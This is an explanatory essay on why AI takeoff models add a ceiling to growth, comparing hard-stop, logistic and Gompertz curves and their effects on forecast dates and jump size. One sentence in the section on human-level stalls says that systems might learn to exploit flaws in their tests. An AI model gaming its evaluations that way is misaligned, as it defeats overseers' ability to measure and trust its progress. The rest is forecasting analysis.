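# Why AI takeoff models level off at the end, and what the levelling assumes

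## What a takeoff model calculates and what it means for one to level off

A takeoff model is a set of equations that simulates how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Forecasters distinguish it from "timelines", which concern when that automation arrives. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers only timelines. Its forecast ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which is about where a takeoff model begins.

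In 1965 I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Part of that loop now exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026 and, in August, completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. A takeoff model calculates whether such a loop, once humans are no longer part of it, speeds up, holds steady or fades. Many of these models, run without any limit, give infinite capability at a finite date, so modellers add something that makes the curve level off.

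### Compute, software and the loop

AI systems improve when developers use more computing hardware ("compute") or use it better. In this literature, "software" covers everything that affects how well the hardware is used, including algorithms, data, training methods and scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in teams). Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the chips, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that Ajeya Cotra used this measure in her 2020 forecast, converting expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute.

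The quantities grow so fast that modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate that effective compute has recently grown by about one OOM a year, and assume that hardware and software each account for half of AI progress. Their "three years of progress" therefore means a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

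Software is harder to count than chips. Davidson and Houlden say it has doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when another improvement helps research as much as twice the copies would. They estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. By their measure, software has doubled about every three months, because they judge a smarter system to be worth more than a second copy of the old one. They acknowledge that their results depend on speculative assumptions about how many extra copies a smarter system is worth.

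Full automation is the point at which AI can replace all the human researchers at an AI company. From then on, better software supplies more research labour on the same chips, and that labour produces better software. The AI workforce would be large from the first day. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, while models working on research tasks use about 500,000 tokens for what takes a human one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

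Easy improvements go first, which works against this. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the balance with simple arithmetic in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of systems. Now suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The doublings then last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, each three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as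 many papers as the last.

### The law of motion

Recent models replace the papers with an equation that economists use for innovation, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. In Davidson and Houlden's version, leaving out some scaling constants:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = L^α C^(1−α), with L proportional to S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research input, which combines research labour L and experimental compute C. The constant a sets the starting speed. The last condition represents full automation. AI systems do all the research, so doubling the level of software doubles the labour.

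The three exponents carry the argument:

- λ (lambda) stands for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress, because they get in each other's way. At λ = 0.6, doubling research input raises the pace by about 50%.
- β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. The larger it is, the more each advance in software raises the cost of the next.
- α (alpha) is labour's share in research, as against the share of experiment compute. At α = 0.5, four times the labour with the same chips gives only twice the research input.

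Davidson and Houlden's median estimates correspond to λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α = 0.5. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The way the model combines labour and compute is itself a strong assumption, because it lets ever more labour make up for a fixed number of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if labour is a poorer substitute for compute than this assumes, a fixed number of chips puts an upper bound on research input, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

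To see where the equations lead, hold C constant. R is then proportional to S^α, because labour is proportional to software, and R^λ is proportional to S^(λα). Multiplying by S^(1−β) leaves a single line:

dS/dt = k S^m, where m = 1 + λα − β

This m is the growth exponent. It exceeds 1 when λα is larger than β, that is, when the extra labour from better software outweighs the extra difficulty of the next improvement. The literature more often states the same comparison as a ratio, the returns to software research:

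r = λα / β

In words, r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since m − 1 = λα − β = β(r − 1), and β is positive, m exceeds 1 exactly when r does. (Some papers write r for the exponent itself.)

Both r and m show whether progress speeds up or slows down, but r alone does not determine how quickly. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden's medians give r = 1.2 and m = 1.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and the pace of progress doubles only after software has doubled 20 times, a millionfold gain. Chan and colleagues leave out experiment compute (in effect α = 1) and average estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Their r of about 1.4 is not much higher, but their m is 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first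 takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. Their λ is odd, since a value above 1 would mean that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they duplicate each other's work.

Nobody knows on which side of 1 the true value lies. Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. The three central estimates that Chan and colleagues use lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals reach below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to putting all of software into one number, because no quantity of mediocre researchers need add up to a great one. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the output per unit of compute on those tasks, requires both to improve fast enough, and gets an explosion in 49% of his simulations.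 (He also uses "effective compute" for something else, the research labour that a stock of chips supplies.)

Names for the accelerating case vary too. METR (2026), in a later note, found writers using "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback at all, for feedback strong enough to beat exponential growth, and for fully autonomous growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. In the equation above, that is m > 1 with C fixed. Holding C fixed is a simplification that isolates the software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also include feedback loops through other research sectors and through economic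 output, and ask whether all the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

### Slowing, exponential and singular growth

If A is the quantity a model tracks, the simplest case is dA/dt = A^m, starting from A = 1. The shape of A's path over time then depends only on the exponent m.

| Growth exponent | Regime | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.8 | A at t = 2 | A at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | slowing | 2.25 | 3.6 | 4 | 9 |
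| m = 1 | exponential | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 55 |
| m = 1.5 | singular | 4 | 100 | infinite | no value |

In the slowing regime, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A never stops rising. At m = 1, the growth rate is constant. Above 1, it rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite time. For m = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)^2, which goes to infinity as t approaches 2. Most of the growth happens shortly before then. A is 4 at t = 1, 10,000 at t = 1.98 and a million at t = 1.998.

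A finite-time singularity is a date at which a model's equation gives an infinite value. For any exponent m above 1, the singularity comes A₀^(1−m) / (k(m − 1)) after the start, where A₀ is the starting level. Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up at full automation is eightfold, which cuts the doubling time of software from three months to about 11 days. With m at only 1.05 and no ceiling, all the doublings that follow take about 11 months in total. In Chan and colleagues' example, the same total is 19 months, and progress becomes ten times faster two months before the end of that period.

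In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with this kind of singularity to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that they even named the day on which it became infinite, a Friday the 13th of November. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone who works on AI takeoff expects the infinity to happen. Modellers treat the equation as a good fit for part of the path and assume that something unmodelled takes over before the singular date. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential and still stay finite at every date, as it does under dA/dt = A log A, a case the power law A^m does not cover.

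### Three things called levelling off

What takes over could flatten the path in several ways, and people use the same words for all of them. Ord distinguishes three.

Levelling off can mean three things. The level of A may stop rising, so that A approaches a ceiling and progress ends. The growth rate may stop rising, so that A grows exponentially and keeps doubling at whatever speed it has reached. Or the yearly gain may stop rising, so that A follows a straight line and increases by the same amount every year.

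Suppose a system stands at 1,000 units when its progress levels off. Ten years later, it is still at about 1,000 if it has reached a ceiling, at 11,000 if it gains a fixed 1,000 units a year, and above a million if its growth rate stays at one doubling a year.

Charts can make growth that has no ceiling look as if it is levelling off. Takeoff curves usually have to be plotted on a logarithmic axis, on which each step up is a factor of ten. Exponential growth is a straight line on such an axis. A constant yearly gain and the slowing regime with m below 1 both bend over as if nearing a ceiling, although neither has one. The choice of measure can also change the shape of the curve. In Ord's chess example, the usual Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength. A benchmark score can go flat for a different reason,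 because a percentage stops at 100 however capable the system becomes.

### The date, the peak pace and the capability jump

Three outputs of a takeoff model are worth following. The first is the date of a milestone, such as when AI exceeds the best human experts by some stated margin. The second is the peak pace, the fastest progress the model run reaches, which modellers often express in years of ordinary progress per year. Davidson and Houlden estimate a related quantity. They give about a 60% chance that software alone produces more than three years' worth of recent AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. The third output is the capability jump, the total gain in OOMs of effective compute between full automation and levelling off.

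Changing one assumption can change some of these quantities and not others. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes everything happen twice as fast and doubles the peak pace, but the software ends at the same ceiling. If dA/dt = A^1.5 again and growth runs unchecked until it hits a ceiling, A passes 100 at t = 1.8 whether the ceiling is 10,000 or a million. Raising the ceiling from 10,000 to a million makes the run only 0.018 longer, but the peak growth rate is ten times higher and A grows by six OOMs instead of four. The ceiling would also affect when A passes 100 if growth started to slow well below it.

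## Why modellers add a limit at the end

Modellers give several reasons for making the curve flatten. Most of them show only that growth has to end somewhere. A forecast of a small takeoff also requires the end to be close to the starting point, and an S-shaped curve further assumes that progress slows gradually on the way up.

### When the equation gives infinity

The oldest reason is that the equation produces an infinite value, which cannot be literally true. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, ran into this in an early model of the loop. He followed the size c of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, which starts at 1 and grows as money buys more machines:

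dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here x is the computing power that a dollar buys. R is yearly spending, on a scale where R = 1 buys as much capacity in a year, at the starting price, as the whole human community has. The second line makes computing get cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years, the usual rate at the time. Together the two lines give

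dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2. The community becomes infinite in finite time for any positive R, and at R = 0.1 this happens after about 11 years.

Solomonoff did not add a ceiling. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. So he claimed only that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. In his equation, it passes that size about six weeks before the infinite date, so the very end of the curve hardly affects his forecast. But the equation still has to hold until computing is about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start of the run, after a thousandfold fall in price that he expected between 1985 and the start. Together, the two falls come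 to almost seven orders of magnitude. He saw technologies on the horizon for "several" orders of magnitude, and said that beyond those there was only faith based on past performance.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec reduced the problem to two quantities, the world's knowledge W and computer speed V. He set V = exp(W), so each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, computers improve exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = exp(W). Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. A millionfold increase in speed takes only about 14 units of knowledge, where one unit is what unaided humans add in one unit of time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003)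 uses a single equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), whose solution is infinite at t = n. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 gave a singularity, and his solution shows that any exponent above 1 does. None of these equations contains a term that stops the growth.

In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), Hal Finney doubted that similar mathematics, which he had presented himself, would hold. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Recent models include both effects, as β and λ, and still go to infinity whenever r is above 1. Diminishing returns of this kind lower the growth exponent, which may prevent an explosion, but they do not create a ceiling.

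An infinite value is not always absurd, because it can come from the choice of measure. Toby Ord, in Forethought's paper on the dynamics of explosions, gives the example of a system rated by its average time between mistakes. If it stops making mistakes on some kind of task, that number goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. This explanation doesn't work for models that track software efficiency, because infinite efficiency would mean doing a task with no computation at all. In those models, the infinity does show that the equation fails at some point, but not where it fails or whether growth slows down first.

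### Using a model without an ending

One response is to keep the equation unchanged but stop trusting it before the singular date. Ord compares this with population growth, where an exponential describes the early years well even though crowding later slows growth. Singular growth will probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level. If the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the curve may be right for only a short time but over an enormous range of capability. Ord considers the model successful if it predicts that range better than equally simple curves do, and cites Anders Sandberg's 2013 survey of singularity models on this point. Sandberg complained that critics dismissed a technological singularity as unphysical because they assumed it required a mathematical one.

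This defence works for dates if the milestone lies well below the level at which some limit starts to matter, as with Solomonoff's hundredfold community. It does not work for the peak pace or the capability jump, because both are infinite if nothing ends the growth. Davidson and Houlden wanted to know how big a software explosion would be, so they needed a ceiling.

### The pocket calculator

The best physical reason for a ceiling on software is that every task takes some minimum of computation, so efficiency on a given task cannot rise for ever. A machine that answers a question must at least read it, and no program will run an expert's mind on a pocket calculator. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes a similar point about training, that nobody is likely to train a billion parameters with one subtraction.

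The argument about efficiency also applies to capability if the hardware is fixed. A computer with N bits of memory can hold at most 2^N different programs. Because that number is finite, any scale that gives each program a finite score has a highest score. But one kilobyte already allows about 10^2466 programs, and counting them doesn't show how much better the best one is than anything people have written.

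For sorting a list, we know where the ceiling is. The same essay cites sorting as an example of large gains coming first, with bubble sort in 1956, quicksort in 1959 and only slight improvements since. To sort a million items in random order, bubble sort makes about 500 billion comparisons and quicksort about 28 million, an 18,000-fold gain. Mathematicians can prove that any method that works by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million on average, so after quicksort at most a factor of about 1.5 was left. Progress got close to the ceiling in one jump, without slowing gradually on the way. But we know this only because of a proof about one narrow task, and nobody has a comparable proof for the ability to do AI research. The pocket calculator example shows that a given stock of chips has a ceiling, but not how far away it is or whether progress would slow gradually on the way there.

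### S-curves in earlier technologies

The case for a gradual approach to the limit rests mostly on history. Many technologies improved slowly at first, then fast, and then levelled off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the more general claim that in natural finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before a singularity and give it an S shape. The report adds that nobody knows at what point this would happen once AI automates AI research.

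Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a well-known drawing in which capability climbs steeply past the human level and then flattens out far above it. His equations do not produce the flattening. In one of them, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, and Bostrom says its assumptions would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

Ray Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. As each technology exhausts its potential and slows, another takes its place. His main example was computing, where vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Solomonoff had relied on the same kind of succession in 1985. Kurzweil did not deny that physics sets a final limit, but he thought it was very far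 away.

Which reading applies depends on what the model measures. Software, in the broad sense that takeoff models use, resembles Kurzweil's whole sequence more than any single technology in it. If the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, followed an S-curve, software as a whole would follow one only if nothing replaced the transformer in time. But there may be no replacement to find, even though earlier technologies had successors. The historical record makes a gradual slowdown plausible for a single method. It is weaker evidence that software as a whole will slow down gradually, and it does not show that the top of the curve is close to today's level.

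### Keeping a simulation finite

Modellers add a limit partly for computational reasons. Forecasters often run a model thousands of times, each time with inputs picked at random from a plausible range. With β and the initial speed-up at Davidson and Houlden's medians, the highest r in their range makes software infinite about a month after full automation, while the lowest never does. A forecaster who continues such a simulation for two years past full automation has to decide what to do with runs that no longer have a value, since even one infinite run makes the average infinite.

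A cap is one of several ways to handle runs that grow to infinity. The forecaster can also stop each run once it passes the milestone of interest, or report medians, which stay finite as long as fewer than half the runs grow to infinity. Any sufficiently high cap will keep the program working, so the need for one is not evidence of where real progress would end. Nor is it evidence that progress would approach a limit gradually, since a hard stop works just as well. The cap's exact value can still matter a great deal if the forecaster reports the peak pace or the capability jump, because it largely determines these results in the most extreme runs.

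### Whether a limit is the cautious choice

Whether a limit is also a cautious assumption depends on the purpose of the forecast. A low ceiling keeps a forecaster from claiming too much, but it is an optimistic assumption for a company deciding how much safety work to finish before automating its research, because it makes the jump in capability small. Fast progress can also be dangerous under a low ceiling. Ord points out that if AI only made ordinary progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

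He also warns against the opposite mistake. People sometimes assume that nothing would stop one of these explosions short of the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Caution is a reason to try a wide range of ceilings, including high ones, but not a reason to favour a near ceiling or assume a gradual slowdown.

### What the ceiling might be a ceiling on

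The single number in a model can stand for very different obstacles. Ord lists six:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Resources. The solar system has one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
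- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design with the same computing power.
- Training data. Much knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so a very intelligent system could still lack the material to learn certain skills.
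- An earlier stall. Shortcomings of the AI system that starts the process may stop it before it meets any of the other limits.

The limits of silicon and of the Sun's energy matter only in models that let hardware grow, because a model that holds the number of chips fixed covers only software. An algorithmic paradigm limits progress only until someone finds a better one, and AI researchers would presumably be looking. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are likely to come in response to hitting a ceiling but are almost impossible to forecast. If the limit is an early stall, the level where progress stops depends on the system a company happened to start with, so two takeoffs could end at different levels.

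Intelligence itself has a formal upper bound. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical agent with the highest possible average score over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it from below, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computing power to improve steadily. So theorists can define the maximum but can't tell how close to it any real system could get.

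The kind of obstacle also affects how progress slows. Ord distinguishes a system that runs out of room for improvement as it nears some form of perfection from one that is held back by its own growing size or complexity. The second kind could stop improving well short of the best possible design.

### From "a ceiling exists" to "the ceiling is near"

Sceptics often argue that a large takeoff is unlikely because nothing grows exponentially for ever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* uses the standard example of bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of the dish. It recognises that this general rule is not enough, since a limit that AI meets only after using up the resources of the universe would not prevent a large takeoff. The argument therefore depends on a second claim, that the limits set in at the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten.

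That claim needs its own evidence. In the bacteria example, if one cell doubles thirty times before the dish is full, the population still grows a billionfold. The essay also argues that one constraint is enough to refute a believer in exponential growth, who must therefore deny them all. But a few orders of magnitude of growth would be enough for a takeoff, and a constraint beyond that range would not prevent it. One reader replied that he too expected an S-curve, but with its top far above human level, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal.

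The essay gives five reasons to think the limits are close, but they are not equally relevant to a software loop. Slower progress in chips is irrelevant if the loop runs on chips that a company already has. Limits to better algorithms would matter directly, but in the discussion below the essay the author called that argument the weakest of the five. The unpredictability of the world limits what a very capable system could achieve, but it does not show that better AI systems cannot be built. The need to test ideas in the real world is a serious obstacle, though it mainly limits the speed of progress.

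The remaining limit is data. The author assumed that AI systems learn mostly from books and the internet and would struggle to go beyond what humans have written there. Training has since changed. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often built on artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. They also cite a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. This is evidence against a ceiling at existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence for fields where checking an idea requires a slow experiment, and the essay's case was always stronger in those fields.

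Genewein and colleagues give further reasons why progress might stall near human level. One is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones. They think a modern model whose training text contained only the science known before Newton, however much of it there was, would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Humans did get there, but over generations, by collecting new observations and building on each step. Another reason is that a system can improve only if something distinguishes better results from worse ones, and above human level there are no human answers to compare with. Progress might then stall, or systems might learn to exploit flaws in their tests.

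Still, they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least for groups of systems working together. Developers can copy a digital system exactly, run it faster, give it a far larger working memory and pool what its copies learn, and all of these advantages grow with computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers had reached a similar view in 2010. He accepted that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but saw little reason to think that human minds are close to those limits. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and they make a ceiling exactly at human level seem like a coincidence, but they are consistent with a ceiling either ten times or a million times higher.

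Even if individual systems stopped improving, overall progress would not necessarily level off. Genewein and colleagues consider a future in which single systems stay at about human level while effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year. They cite an estimate that sustaining the historical pace of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Effective compute growing at that rate would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year. Those researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and it is unclear which problems a large group of human-level researchers can solve. But Davidson and Houlden's measure counts extra copies as better software, so by that measure software could keep improving for a long time after individual systems stopped getting smarter.

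## Three ways to write the flattening, and what each does to dates and to the size of the jump

Under the law of motion dA/dt = kA^m, A never stops growing, because doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^m at every level of A. Toby Ord, in Forethought's paper on the dynamics of explosions, calls this a by-product of using a simple power law, and notes that more flexible equations produce ceilings very easily.

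Modellers usually add a ceiling by multiplying the growth rate by a factor that starts at or near 1 and shrinks as A rises. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, does this for both hardware and software, so the growth rate of each falls as it nears its theoretical limit. Users can then try different values for these limits. But the modeller must also choose how the factor shrinks, and for some questions that choice matters more than the height of the ceiling.

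### The equations

The easiest case to start with is exponential growth (m = 1), which would continue at a constant rate k without a ceiling. A starts at 1, and K is the ceiling.

Hard stop: dA/dt = kA while A is below K, and 0 from then on

Logistic curve: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Gompertz curve: dA/dt = kA(1 − log A / log K)

With a hard stop, A grows at its full rate until it hits the ceiling. With a logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling that A has reached. With a Gompertz curve, it slows in proportion to the share of the distance to the ceiling that A has covered, measured in orders of magnitude. Benjamin Gompertz published the underlying function in 1825 to describe human mortality, and biologists later used it for tumour growth.

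For a ceiling 4 OOMs above the start (K = 10,000), the growth rates compare as follows, as percentages of the full rate k.

| Progress since the start | Hard stop | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 100% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 2 OOMs | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 3 OOMs | 100% | 90% | 25% |
| 3.7 OOMs (half the ceiling) | 100% | 50% | 7.5% |

When A reaches 1,000, it is at a tenth of the ceiling but has covered three-quarters of the orders of magnitude (OOMs) leading up to it, so the logistic curve still grows at 90% of its full rate and the Gompertz curve at only 25%. The logistic rate depends only on how far A is below the ceiling. One OOM below, it is 90% of the full rate whether the whole climb is 4 OOMs or 40. The Gompertz rate also depends on the length of the climb, and if that is 16 OOMs, growth one OOM below the ceiling is down to about 6% of the full rate.

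### How much warning each curve gives

Unlike a hard stop, a logistic curve gives some warning that growth is about to level off, but the warning comes late. If growth starts at tenfold a year, roughly the recent pace for effective compute, and the ceiling is 4 OOMs above the starting level, the growth rate takes three years to fall by a tenth. It drops to half its initial value within the next year, when effective compute is already within a factor of two of the ceiling.

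On the Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls by the same percentage every year, here 22%. It is down by a tenth after five months and by half after 2.8 years, when progress is still 2 OOMs below the ceiling. An observer who knew that progress followed this curve could work out the ceiling from the early slowdown. It is much harder to say whether real data could show which curve progress is following.

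The slowdown is also easy to miss on a chart with a linear vertical axis, where the Gompertz and logistic curves both look like a steep climb followed by a plateau. In the Gompertz run, the yearly gain in A keeps rising for almost nine years, until A reaches 37% of the ceiling, even though the growth rate falls from the first day. On the logistic curve, the yearly gain peaks at half the ceiling. On a logarithmic axis, the logistic curve is a straight line with a bend at the top, while the Gompertz curve bends all the way up.

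A modeller who chooses the Gompertz curve assumes that the ceiling slows progress even when it is many orders of magnitude away. This could be true if improvements come from a limited stock of ideas and each order of magnitude uses up part of it. A logistic curve or a hard stop fits better if the obstacle is something like a minimum amount of computation per task, which would make little difference until software came close to it. In Forethought's model of a software explosion, Davidson and Houlden assume that research returns shrink steadily as software approaches the ceiling, so progress slows gradually. They acknowledge that returns might instead stay close to their current value until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

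### The date of a milestone three orders of magnitude up

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows tenfold a year. Without a ceiling, it reaches 1,000 in three years. A hard stop anywhere above 1,000 leaves that date unchanged.

For the other two curves, the forecaster can add up the time that each small gain takes. Let x be the number of OOMs gained so far and Y the height of the ceiling in OOMs. The Gompertz equation then becomes

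dx/dt = 1 − x/Y

and the time to reach the milestone, in years, is

t = −Y ln(1 − 3/Y)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a ceiling at 4 OOMs this is −4 ln(0.25), or 5.55 years.

The logistic curve gives the original three years plus a delay:

t = 3 + log₁₀[(1 − 10^(−Y)) / (1 − 10^(3−Y))]

With the same ceiling, the term in square brackets is 0.9999/0.9, and its logarithm is 0.046. The milestone comes after 3.05 years, about 17 days late.

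| Ceiling | Hard stop | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 OOMs | never | never | never |
| 3.1 OOMs | 3 years | 3.69 years | 10.6 years |
| 4 OOMs | 3 years | 3.05 years | 5.55 years |
| 6 OOMs | 3 years | 3.00 years | 4.16 years |
| 11 OOMs | 3 years | 3.00 years | 3.50 years |
| 16 OOMs | 3 years | 3.00 years | 3.32 years |

Davidson and Houlden use low, middle and high ceilings of 6, 11 and 16 OOMs. The choice of ceiling changes the date by less than four hours with a logistic curve and by ten months with a Gompertz curve.

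As the ceiling rises, the delay also shrinks much faster for a logistic curve than for a Gompertz curve. For the logistic curve, each extra OOM between the milestone and the ceiling cuts the delay to about a tenth. For a distant Gompertz ceiling, the delay is roughly x²/(2Y) years, where x is now the height of the milestone, so doubling the distance to the ceiling only halves the delay. To keep the delay under a month, the ceiling has to be about 0.8 OOMs above the milestone for a logistic curve and about 53 OOMs above it for a Gompertz curve, which is far beyond anything Davidson and Houlden consider. In practice, a forecaster who uses a Gompertz curve cannot make the ceiling irrelevant to the date by placing it far away.

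If the ceiling is below the milestone, A never reaches the milestone in any of the three models. The ceilings in the first two rows of the table differ by a factor of only 1.6, but the logistic date changes from never to 3.69 years. If the ceiling is exactly 3 OOMs, A reaches it after three years with a hard stop, while the two smooth curves approach it without ever reaching it.

These times shrink in proportion if progress starts faster. If growth began at ten times the assumed pace, then for a ceiling at 4 OOMs the logistic date would come after about 16 weeks and the Gompertz date after about 29 weeks. The Gompertz curve would still take 1.8 times as long, but the difference would be three months instead of two and a half years.

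### Between sudden and gradual

A modeller does not have to pick one of these three shapes. In 1959 F. J. Richards proposed a family of growth curves that connects them. One way to write its growth rate, scaled so that it equals k at the start, is

k [1 − (A/K)^v] / [1 − K^(−v)]

The number v sets how suddenly growth slows. At v = 1 the curve is almost exactly the logistic. It approaches a hard stop as v rises towards infinity and the Gompertz curve as v falls towards zero. With the ceiling at 4 OOMs, the milestone comes at 3.29 years for v = 0.5, 3.83 years for v = 0.25 and 4.61 years for v = 0.1. A forecaster without a good reason to prefer one shape could treat v as an uncertain input, like the height of the ceiling.

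The Gompertz curve also implicitly assumes where the slowdown starts. A takeoff model's run usually begins at full automation, so the Gompertz growth rate is at its full value there and falls from then on. But there is no obvious reason for a limit on software to begin to matter just when AI replaces the last human researcher. If the same equation also described the years before full automation, growth would have been faster then. With a ceiling 4 OOMs above full automation, A would have grown a hundredfold a year when it was 4 OOMs below full automation.

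Biologists had the same problem with tumours, because the Gompertz equation predicts impossibly fast growth when a tumour is very small. One of their solutions is to use exponential growth up to a threshold size and the Gompertz curve above it. In the milestone example, if growth stays at its full rate for the first 2 OOMs and then slows along a Gompertz curve over the remaining 2, A reaches 1,000 after 3.39 years instead of 5.55. This removes most of the delay while keeping the same ceiling and a gradual slowdown.

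### When growth accelerates

When growth accelerates, each order of magnitude takes less time than the last, so the height of a hard stop hardly affects when the run ends. In the earlier example, where dA/dt = A^1.5 and A starts at 1, a stop at 10^4 ends the run at t = 1.98. Raising the stop to 10^8 delays the end by only about 0.02, or about a week if t is in years, but increases the jump from 4 orders of magnitude to 8.

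The peak growth rate changes even more. In this example the growth rate is the square root of A, so it reaches 100 times its starting value with a ceiling of 10^4 and 10,000 times with a ceiling of 10^8. With time in years, A would double every two and a half days just before the lower ceiling and every 36 minutes just before the higher one. Few research processes could plausibly run that fast, so something else may limit the speed before A reaches a high ceiling.

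Smooth ceilings work differently here because the slowdown acts against the acceleration. The next table uses A^1.5 multiplied by the same logistic and Gompertz factors as before.

| Form | Ceiling | Time when A passes 100 | Peak growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 10^4 | 1.80 | 100 |
| Hard stop | 10^8 | 1.80 | 10,000 |
| Logistic | 10^4 | 1.80 | 38 |
| Logistic | 10^8 | 1.80 | 3,850 |
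| Gompertz | 10^4 | 2.21 | 8 |
| Gompertz | 10^8 | 1.97 | 400 |

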